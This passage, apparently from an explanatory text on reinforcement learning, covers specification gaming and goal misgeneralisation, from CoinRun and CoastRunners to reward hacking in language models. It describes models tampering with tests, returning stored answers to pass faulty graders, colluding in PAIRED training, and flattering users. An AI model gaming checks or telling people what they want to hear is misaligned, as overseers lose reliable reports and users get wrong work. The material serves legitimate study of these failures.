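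Narrower rules may suppress less useful behavior. Baker and colleagues also built a simpler arena in which agents lost reward for taking an object outside, a rule that covers the ramp trick. The first four strategies still appeared. Ramps could not be locked in this arena, so the hiders pulled the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. Agents can therefore still learn to use tools under such a rule, though the rule's exact effect is unclear because the arena differed from the main one in other ways.

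The programmers could have prevented surfing with an equally narrow rule, by letting agents apply the force for moving only while touching the ground. This would not have affected the forts. But to write that rule in advance, they would have needed to know that surfing was possible. OpenAI's *emergent tool use*, a post about the project, says the researchers had not known that their environment supported some of the strategies the agents found.

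## How does the range of training situations decide which goal is learned?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the environment's rules have no gaps. It learns only from the situations it meets in training, so if two goals earn the same reward in all of them, training cannot favour one over the other. In the corridor, an agent that starts at A gets a return of 4.05 whether it follows the rule "walk to Goal" or the rule "walk right". In a mirror image of the corridor, with Goal on the left, the first rule still returns 4.05 but the second returns 0. Watching the agent in the original corridor would not have shown which rule it had learned.

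### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program can generate as many different levels as a researcher wants.

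Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In *goal misgeneralisation* like this, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that the designer did not intend.

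The success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the end often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment with the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward.

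In training the coin always lay beside the end wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. The agent kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it got that far, so "move right" describes its behaviour better. But the training method also used a second network, called the critic, to estimate future reward. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward and levels.

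Shah and colleagues explain that when the reward doesn't settle which goal an agent learns, the outcome depends on chance and on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to pick up some patterns more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that occur more often. In one of their experiments, an agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

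A little variety of the right kind in training can greatly affect which goal an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomness helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. The 100,000 original levels also varied, but only in ways that taught the agent to deal with obstacles. Varying the location helped less in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

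### Following the wrong partner

Langosco and colleagues designed their tests to produce goal misgeneralisation, but it also arose unplanned in a DeepMind agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. The order changed in every episode, and the agent received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it was often accompanied by a programmed bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

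Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards. The agent had never been rewarded directly for following, but the partner was always right in training, so following it earned the same rewards as visiting the spheres in the correct order. The designers had also trained the agent to predict the partner's position. This auxiliary task did not change the rewards, but it may have made following easier to learn because the network already had to track the partner.

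With the anti-expert, the agent scored much worse than one that moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and its score fell far less. Some ordinary ways of making agents more reliable may therefore backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate, biased model of reward. Improving the model of the world would make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

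The length of an episode also limits the situations an agent meets. In another test by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters on contact. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields, and gathered fewer apples as a result. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they switched to apples.

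### Was the specification correct?

Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) state in the DeepMind post *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that goal misgeneralisation can occur even with "a correct specification". But DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, which Krakovna also co-wrote, counted the choice of training environment as part of the specification. By that definition, the CoinRun levels and the partners that never made a mistake were both misspecifications.

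The conflict is mostly about terminology. In the 2022 paper, "specification" means the function that scores the agent. Shah and colleagues say this function gives incorrect feedback in specification gaming, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also uses this narrow sense, calling the coin task correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. The title of the 2022 post, which mentions only "correct rewards", is more precise than its text.

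The narrow usage is useful in practice because it separates failures that a designer can detect by monitoring the reward from those that need another check. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. A designer who kept calculating the reward after training would see the CoinRun agent's score drop, but the score of the boat that circled for bonus targets would stay high.

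Rewriting the reward would not have fixed the problem in CoinRun. Suppose the designer had added a penalty for reaching the end of the level without the coin. In the original levels the coin was always at the end, so the penalty would almost never have applied, and training would have gone much as before. A reward function can be correct for every possible level and still give the agent no information about levels it never encounters in training.

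The wide usage makes it easier to see that somebody chose the training levels and could have chosen others. Even Langosco and colleagues, who call goal misgeneralisation a distinct problem from reward misspecification, write that more varied environments or a different inductive bias may be necessary "to specify" the intended behaviour. But since no set of levels covers every situation, almost any failure in a new one can then count as a misspecification. The wide usage also draws attention away from the learning algorithm, although a different algorithm might have learned to go for the coin in the same levels. Even in the wide sense, CoinRun is not specification gaming, because the agent did what the designer wanted during training, and in the changed levels it failed by both the reward's standard and the designer's.

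The right remedy depends on which failure has occurred, and this can be hard to establish. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful requests, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred such answers. Adding harmful requests to the training would help if there had been too few, but if the raters preferred harmful answers, it could make the model worse unless OpenAI also changed their instructions.

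### Using terrain in place of detailed rewards

If the range of training situations affects which goals fit the reward, designers can influence those goals by choosing the situations. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained several simulated bodies on varied terrain with obstacles, using a simple reward based on forward progress. The agents learned to run, jump, crouch and turn, although no reward described these movements. This is notable because simulated walking is known to be sensitive to the choice of reward, which designers often adjust by hand.

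A hurdle can replace a reward for jumping, because an agent that cannot jump stops making progress when it reaches the hurdle. An agent could collect a shaping reward for jumping by jumping up and down on the spot, but that would not get it past a hurdle. Terrain can only train behavior that is needed to cross it, so a designer who also wants the robot to move quietly has to put that in the reward. Each new kind of obstacle also adds simulated physics that an agent might exploit.

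The standard way to add variety is *domain randomisation*, which draws the features of each training level at random from a range that the designer sets. A robot might practise with different friction or a different arrangement of objects in every episode. The method is simple, but random draws seldom produce anything structured. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, scattered blocks at random on a grid and trained agents to find a goal among them. The blocks rarely formed long walls, and the agents never solved either of the two hardest human-designed mazes.

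Random levels can also too rarely include the situation that separates the right rule from the wrong one. Suppose one training corridor in 100 is mirrored. "Walk to Goal" still returns 4.05 in every corridor, while "walk right" averages 0.99 × 4.05 = 4.01. Training that stops slightly short of the best possible average could easily leave the wrong rule in place. If one corridor in ten is mirrored, the wrong rule averages only 3.65, so dropping it improves the average much more.

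Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale returns between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the wrong goal leads to clearly worse behaviour than the right one. If training guarantees only that the average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, an agent can meet the guarantee while pursuing the wrong goal in every level. The theorem shows that this is possible, not that it is likely.

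To test how often this happened in practice, they trained agents in three small grid games. With domain randomisation, a mouse that usually found its cheese in one corner learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. A version of the keys and chests game needed about 10%. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may therefore be too low for other tasks.

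### Two agents and a level generator

A designer can train a program to search for informative levels instead of waiting for them to appear. A program that looks only for levels in which the agent scores badly will tend to produce impossible ones, such as a maze with no route to the goal. A better measure is *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. For an agent that has learned to walk right, regret is 0 in the original corridor and 4.05 in the mirrored one, so a search for high regret would find the mirrored corridor.

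Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return, which designers seldom know. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a method called PAIRED, which trains three programs together: a level generator, the agent that the designer wants to train (the *protagonist*) and a second agent (the *antagonist*). Both agents play each level the generator makes, and

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

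PAIRED reduces noise by having each agent play the level several times. It estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. If the antagonist scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the protagonist scores 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The generator and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

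| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents solve it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, by a long route | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, by a short route | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The generator therefore gains no reward from impossible levels. If faster solutions earn more reward, as in the table, the generator earns the most from the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve such levels, the generator has to make harder ones.

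In the two hardest mazes, protagonists trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained against a generator that minimised their score succeeded in 10% and 0%. The goal was always to reach a green square, so these results measure skill and do not show that PAIRED makes agents learn the right goal.

The method depends on the antagonist being a good stand-in for the best possible player. According to *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), if the antagonist stops improving, the protagonist only has to match it and can then learn nothing more from the generator.

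PAIRED also depends on both agents facing the same level. In a maze they do, because the generator finishes building before either agent enters. *AI Finds A Way* describes an attempt to train a simulated robot with PAIRED, where the generator could change the forces on the robot during an episode. The generator appeared to distinguish between the two agents, as it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This increased the difference between their scores, but training did not work.

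Suppose the two agents are equally skilled and would both score 0.6 under the same forces. If the generator raises one agent's score to 0.9 and lowers the other's to 0.2, the formula gives a regret of 0.7, although neither agent has anything to learn from the other. The researchers never fully determined how the generator distinguished the agents. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position identified them. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that identified it to the generator.

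*AI Finds A Way* calls this collusion. The failure arose because the generator could treat the two agents differently, which made the formula a poor measure of regret. Cooperation between the generator and the antagonist was not itself the fault, since the proof that PAIRED works assumes they cooperate as if they were one player. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) later described PAIRED with both agents maximising their own returns and only the generator maximising regret. This would probably not have prevented the failure, because the antagonist would still have gained from gentler treatment.

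A generator that can act during an episode does not always cause this failure. Dennis and colleagues also trained a simulated hopping robot while the generator applied extra torque to its joints at every step. That robot performed better with unfamiliar masses and friction than one trained against a generator that minimised the robot's score.

### Does searching for regret lead to the right goal?

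Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in their grid games, using newer methods that don't use an antagonist. One method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. The researchers estimated regret in two ways. The more accurate estimate used the best possible return in each level, calculated by a program, and the other used the highest return that any attempt at the level had achieved so far.

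In most cases these methods trained on informative levels much more often than random sampling would have. When only 1% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese, while domain randomisation did not. ACCEL with the accurate estimate worked in all three games at every nonzero share of informative levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

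The cruder estimate was less reliable. In the keys and chests game, ACCEL with that estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The informative levels in this game had few chests, so agents rarely got a high return by chance. The best return on record was therefore too low, so the method underestimated regret and passed over the levels it should have used. The accurate estimate requires a program that can solve every level, which is realistic for a small grid but not for most tasks.

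Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that an agent with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret cannot have this problem on any level it meets later. But this guarantee covers only levels the designer's program can produce. If the program always puts the cheese in the corner, searching its levels for regret cannot help. ACCEL could still succeed when no original level was informative, but only if its random changes could move the cheese.

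The designer still has to decide which features can vary, and Shah and colleagues consider anticipating every kind of variety that will matter to be a core difficulty. The reward must also be correct in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in exactly those levels. If so, a method that seeks out rare levels would train the agent on the reward's mistakes more often.

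Sometimes the designer has not yet decided what the goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines rather than yellow things. A few training mazes with both objects would have taught the agent which one to pursue, but the designer would first have had to choose which one to reward.

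## Can a failure be blamed on the reward, the environment or the auxiliary rewards alone?

When an agent does something unwanted, its designers have to decide what to fix. This is easy if one part of the specification is plainly wrong, but often several parts contributed to the failure, and changing any one of them would have prevented it. The best-known example is the boat that circled to collect bonus targets. Published accounts disagree even about which kind of reward it was collecting.

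### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, so they used it as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

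The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and it never finished the race. On average it scored about 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way.

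Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward that the agent received on the way to the finish. OpenAI describes them as the game's own score and mentions no separate reward for finishing. A learning algorithm receives a single number at each step in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Whether the points were a main reward or an auxiliary one depends on what the designers meant them to do.

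The difference does matter for the repair. If the points had supplemented a reward for finishing quickly, the designers could have replaced them with potential-based shaping, and finishing would have been optimal. If the points were the whole reward, such shaping would have had no correct task to preserve, so the designers would first have had to write a reward for finishing.

In both accounts, the scoring was only part of the cause. The agent also needed several reappearing targets close together and open water to turn in. *AI Finds A Way* suggests that with slightly different targets or no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever, and concludes that designers cannot analyse a reward function without its environment. This is a judgement about the game, not an experimental result, but the effect of such changes is easy to calculate in the corridor.

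### The same bonus in different corridors

In the corridor of four squares (A, B, C and Goal), the agent gets a bonus of 1 for entering B and a reward of 5 for reaching Goal. Both amounts are the same in every row of this table.

| Set-up | Shuttling between A and B | Walking to Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original, γ = 0.9 | 5.26 | 5.05 |
| Bonus available only every fourth step, γ = 0.9 | 2.91 | 5.05 |
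| Bonus available only once, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 5.05 |
| Original bonus, square C removed, γ = 0.9 | 5.26 | 5.50 |
| Original corridor and bonus, γ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.25 |
| Bonus available only every fourth step, γ = 0.99 | 25.38 | 5.90 |

Making the agent wait longer for the bonus is like making the targets in the lagoon reappear more slowly. Shuttling then returns

1 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ + … = 1/(1 − 0.6561) = 2.91

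and finishing becomes the better policy. Removing C has the same effect in a different way, by bringing Goal one step closer. With γ = 0.5, the designer has changed neither the corridor nor the rewards, but later bonuses are worth so little that the agent does better to finish.

The last row combines the slower bonus with a discount factor of 0.99, and shuttling again returns much more than finishing. The slower bonus therefore fixed the problem for only one discount factor. A bonus that the agent can collect only once is safer. Finishing then returns 1 + 5γ² and shuttling returns 1, so finishing is better at any discount factor γ above 0.

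OpenAI mentions a similar danger in carrying a reward from one setting to another. One of its proposed remedies was to train an agent on many games and have it infer a common-sense reward for a new one. But if leaving the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, the agent might wrongly infer that leaving the road also matters little where the stakes are higher.

### One fault, two repairs

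It is not obvious whether the waiting time for the bonus is part of the reward or the environment. In CoastRunners the targets disappear and come back, so the waiting time is part of the environment. In the corridor there may be nothing on square B, only a line of code that sets when the agent gets the bonus. The agent's best policy is the same either way.

Many faults can be repaired on either side. To stop the shuttling, the designer could fit doors that lock behind the agent, which changes the environment, or could charge a penalty p for every move to the left, which changes the reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent has just collected the bonus at B. Walking to Goal from there returns 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. If the agent first goes to C and back for another bonus, it gets

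0.81 × (1 − p + 4.05)

which is less than 4.05 if p is above 0.05. (A trip back to A stops being worthwhile at a slightly smaller penalty.) So a penalty of 0.06 and a set of locking doors lead to the same optimal policy.

*AI Finds A Way* sorts its cases into failures of the reward and failures of the environment, but this kind of equivalence makes the sorting difficult. It lists the StarCraft agents that handed their units to the built-in computer player as an environment failure because the researchers changed how the boundary worked. If they had penalised the agents instead, the paper would have listed the same behaviour as a reward failure. It also lists the hiders who ran away forever as an environment failure, although the researchers added both walls and a penalty. The paper calls the distinction between the two kinds of failure "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental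 constraints specify a task together. But a label based on the repair records how the researchers responded, and may reveal little about what went wrong.

In one case, researchers fixed a faulty reward by changing what people saw. They trained a robot hand to grasp objects by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The people saw the scene from only one angle, and the agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand seemed to be grasping it. The reward was wrong because it came from people who approved of a failed grasp. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, without changing the question they asked.

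For some failures, the designer can intervene in more than two places. When the Pokémon agent stayed near the flowers, the designer could have changed the novelty bonus, the animations or what the agent observed.

### Where the repairs differ

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but an agent can't take an option that the designer has removed. In the corridor, a penalty of 0.5 for moving left is ten times what is needed at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the penalty has to be above 0.90, and with only 0.5 the agent can get 25.6 by going back and forth between B and C, but only 5.90 by finishing. Locked doors prevent this back-and-forth at every discount factor and bonus size.

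A penalty can also miss part of the behaviour. If the designer of the corridor penalises only the move from B to A, the agent can move back and forth between B and C and still get the original return of 5.26.

In principle, a large enough penalty works as well as a ban, but to set its size the designer has to know how much the agent could gain by accepting the penalty. If the agent can incur a huge penalty by accident, it also has a reason to avoid useful actions that carry even a slight risk of doing so.

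*AI Finds A Way* describes a case in which removing actions was the natural choice. Researchers trained an agent to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The agent kept the plasma stable, but partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared the machine would break and asked the team not to use the strategy again. The team removed those coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it, and the new controller worked without the strain. A penalty would have required them to measure the strain and decide how to weigh it against stability.

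Removing an option also removes its good uses. If Goal is sometimes on the left, doors that prevent leftward moves make the task impossible in those cases. A penalty of 0.1 per leftward move would reduce the agent's return by only about 0.27 over the three steps to Goal, so the agent would still go there.

A rule also has to hold wherever the agent is deployed. If the locking doors exist only in a simulator, the agent never learns not to turn back, and it may start shuttling in a real corridor without doors. An agent trained with a penalty has at least had a reason to learn this. The tokamak repair does not depend on the simulator in this way, because the controller itself has no way to use the coils.

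### Failures with one clear culprit

In a weak sense, every failure is due to both the environment and the reward, because the environment has to make the behaviour possible and the reward has to make it worthwhile. Making the bricks impossible to turn over would have prevented the flip in the Lego task, but it would be odd to blame the simulator, because real bricks do turn over. The mistake was in the reward code, which measured the wrong face of the brick.

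With the learned copy of Doom, the fault was in the environment. Both the copy and the real game rewarded survival, but only the copy let the agent stop fireballs by moving in a certain way. We can blame a single part in these cases because each part has its own standard. A simulator should match what it simulates, and a reward should match a plain statement of the goal.

By that standard, the reward was at fault in CoastRunners. The game worked as it should, but the score measured hits on targets, and the researchers wanted the agent to finish the race. On a course with a different layout, a high score might have required finishing, and the fault could have stayed hidden indefinitely. The researchers' mistake was to assume that the score was good enough for this course, as it would have been for some others.

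Potential-based auxiliary rewards avoid this dependence on the layout. A designer who uses another kind of bonus is relying on the environment to make it safe. If the bonus then causes a loop, it seems fair to blame the bonus, even though changing the layout would also have stopped the loop.

### The same rewards with a different starting point

People who play CoastRunners have the same score and the same lagoon as the agent, yet OpenAI expects the vast majority of them would try to complete the course. A learner's prior knowledge may therefore affect whether it exploits a fault. Minecraft, a building game, offers a closer comparison because researchers trained two agents on the same rewards from different starting points.

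In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI researchers wanted an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, using the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person. The agent has to collect logs, turn them into planks, build a crafting table, use it to make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone with the pickaxe, and then make several more tools. The researchers rewarded each item along the way, for example with 1 for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe. They limited how many of most items earned a reward, so the agent could not keep earning rewards by collecting logs.

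An agent that started from random behaviour earned almost nothing. The researchers had more success with a general model that had learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of online video. They also produced an "early-game" model by training the general model further on videos of people starting a new game. Reinforcement learning brought the general model to a reward of about 13 and the early-game model to 25. The agent that started from the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

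According to *AI Finds A Way*, the agent that started from the general model had learned to exploit a glitch. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The item is useless, and the game does not record it as crafted, but the reward program counted it as obtained. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table this way, but without a real table it could not make a wooden pickaxe.

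The agent that started from the early-game model did not do this. The researchers hypothesize that it was better at the basic steps, so it made real tools and learned what they could lead to. Figures in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* fit this explanation. Before reinforcement learning, a larger version of the general model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for skilled human players. Training on early-game videos raised the model's rate by a factor of 2.5. An agent that rarely makes real tables has few chances to learn why they are better than fake ones.

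The evidence is thin, however. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that the agent trained from the general model got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces, which it could not have done without a working pickaxe. The paper attributes the agent's lack of further progress to the general model's very low chance of smelting iron. The glitch may have appeared in a different run from the one in the published results. Each result also comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

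The two agents may not have had quite the same specification either. The researchers added an auxiliary loss that discouraged each agent from departing too far from its own pretrained policy, and this probably pushed the two agents towards different behaviour. Without the loss, the agent that started from the early-game model learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

### Is the algorithm ever to blame?

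Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The Minecraft case supports them insofar as the trick required both the glitch and the faulty check for items. If the reward program had counted only items the agent had actually crafted, neither agent could have earned anything from the trick.

*AI Finds A Way* gives further evidence by describing exploits that recurred under very different algorithms. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, selecting for fast horizontal movement. Some became tall, rigid structures that scored well by falling over, and reinforcement learning later produced similar body shapes in another simulator. The humanoid that glided on its hips resembles an earlier six-legged robot, which an evolutionary method taught to move upside down without using its feet. If several algorithms find the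 same exploit, the specification is probably the main cause. But a collection of surprising failures leaves out the algorithms that never found the exploit, so it cannot show how much the choice of algorithm matters.

The claim is weakest for exploits that earn less reward than the intended behaviour, as flipping the Lego brick probably did. A better learner would also have given up the Minecraft trick. *AI Finds A Way* points out that this trick earns reward immediately but lowers the total, because the agent cannot go on to the more valuable items.

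Whether Minecraft is a counterexample also depends on whether the pretraining videos are part of the task specification. Krakovna and colleagues use that term for "many aspects of the agent development process", and the Minecraft researchers chose the videos as deliberately as they chose the rewards. If the videos are part of the specification, the two agents had different specifications and Minecraft does not contradict the claim. But by the same reasoning, almost any decision about training, including the choice of algorithm, would be part of the specification, and then no failure could count against the claim.

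## How are tasks specified for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more prior knowledge than the Minecraft agents had, and its designers can also tell it in words what they want. The robot arm that flipped the Lego brick never received the English sentence about stacking, whereas a model that writes code receives such a sentence in its *prompt*, the text it gets before it responds. Its reward comes from a separate source, usually a program or another model that scores the response. The model can therefore receive a correct description of the task and still be rewarded for doing something else.

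### Prompts, graders and tools

Yang and colleagues describe language models using the parts of a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one complete response. Each new token is just added to the text, so a model that only writes has hardly any environment in the earlier sense. A model that can run commands has an environment because the files, tools and permissions its designers provide determine what each command does. If a coding model has permission to edit the file that contains its tests, it can edit the tests, just as the hiders could push a ramp through the wall.

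Formally, the prompt is only part of the starting state, although a person would read it as a description of the goal. Following the prompt earns no reward by itself, so training makes the model more likely to follow it only where doing so raises the reward.

The score comes from a *grader*. This can be a model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, or a fixed rule, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on a program. It can also be a language model acting as a judge, often with a *rubric*, which lists criteria and the points for each. Yang and colleagues mention that such judges tend to favour longer responses and are sensitive to the order of the responses.

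Designers often add auxiliary rewards for format, length or style. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained coding models at the UK AI Security Institute with a weight of 4 on passing the tests and 1 on formatting the reasoning as required. With these weights, a model gets some reward for correctly formatted reasoning even if its code fails the tests, but never enough to make up for the failure.

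A length penalty can change the task more. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each token costs c. If the model reasons for 5,000 tokens it is right 80% of the time, and if it reasons for 500 it is right 50% of the time. The longer reasoning is better only if

0.8 − 5,000c > 0.5 − 500c

which means that c must be below about 0.00007. A designer who pays for computing time may want this trade-off, but a slightly larger penalty would teach the model to settle for being wrong half the time. A discount factor below 1, which designers of language models rarely use, would also favour shorter responses, although nothing in the grader would show it.

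Yang and colleagues warn that each extra reward term gives the model something else to exploit. For example, a reward for steps that look careful can teach a model to insert the connecting words of a rigorous argument without reasoning rigorously.

### One coding task with a wrong test

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, and the grader runs three tests.

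| List | Answer required by the test |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| 5, 7 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 6 | 8 |

The third test contains a mistake, because the correct answer is 10. The model can see the tests, and it receives a reward of 1 if its program passes all three and 0 otherwise.

| Response | Reward | Correct on other lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the even numbers | 0 | Yes |
| Adds the even numbers, but returns 8 for the list 2, 2, 6 | 1 | Yes |
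| Returns stored answers for the three lists in the tests | 1 | No |
| Adds each different even number once | 1 | Only if no even number repeats |
| Points out the mistake and submits no program | 0 | No program |

The only program that does what the prompt asks gets no reward. Partial credit would not help much, since the correct program would get 2/3 and the program that stores the answers would still get 1. A careful programmer might write the program that ignores repeated numbers, believing that the tests show what the client really meant, but the grader gives it the same score as the one that stores the answers.

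Many developers train language models with GRPO, in which the model answers the same prompt several times and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose seven of eight responses are the correct program and one adds a special case that returns 8 for the faulty test. The average reward is 1/8, so the reward for the special case is 7/8 above average and the reward for each correct program is 1/8 below. Training makes the special case more likely and the correct program less likely. If all eight responses are correct programs, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from this task. The faulty test therefore harms training only after the model happens to produce a response that passes it.

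In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, and gave it hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated in nearly 100% of its attempts by the end of training.

Correcting the third test would let a program that solves the problem earn the reward again, but it would not remove the reward for storing answers. On a problem too hard for the model to solve, storing answers would still be its best chance of a reward.

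### Exploiting a reward and gaming a task

In this example the model cheats on the task in its prompt, and training rewards the cheating. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people use "reward hacking" to mean both things, although they can occur separately.

*Misspecified-reward exploitation* occurs when a model learns during training to earn a high reward through behaviour that its developers would rather not have rewarded. Nobody can identify it from the behaviour alone, because it depends on which reward the developers used. *Task gaming* is cheating on a task stated in the prompt, and an observer can recognise it without knowing anything about the model's training.

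Flattery is an example of reward exploitation without task gaming. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a simulated medical conversation that partly rewards *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear. A model that learns there to agree with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis is exploiting its reward, but the patient set no test for it to cheat on. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives a harmless example, a model that overuses the word "genuinely" because the reward favours it more than the developers intended.

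Task gaming can also appear without a faulty reward. According to the same article, a model can learn to game tests even when every outcome label in its training is correct. Models can also learn to cheat by imitation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and let them edit the file that checked their answers. It reports that models learned to cheat even when only 1% of the worked examples they were trained to copy contained cheating. There was no reward to exploit at that stage, but the cheating returned when reinforcement learning began, and the reward then strengthened it.

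A model may not need training to pick up a trick. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave several models programs written by another agent that had learned to tamper with tests, then asked them to solve a different problem. With ten such programs as references, Claude Opus 4.7 tampered with the tests in 85% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. These figures measure how readily each model copies a trick, not how often it would cheat unprompted. Outsiders also cannot rule out that the companies' own training had already rewarded similar tricks.

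Correcting every grader used in training would remove the reward for cheating, but a model that had learned to cheat from examples could still cheat once deployed.

### How often models game a stated task

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to measure specification gaming in finished models. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly but the developers or users did not intend it.

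| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the service more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones |
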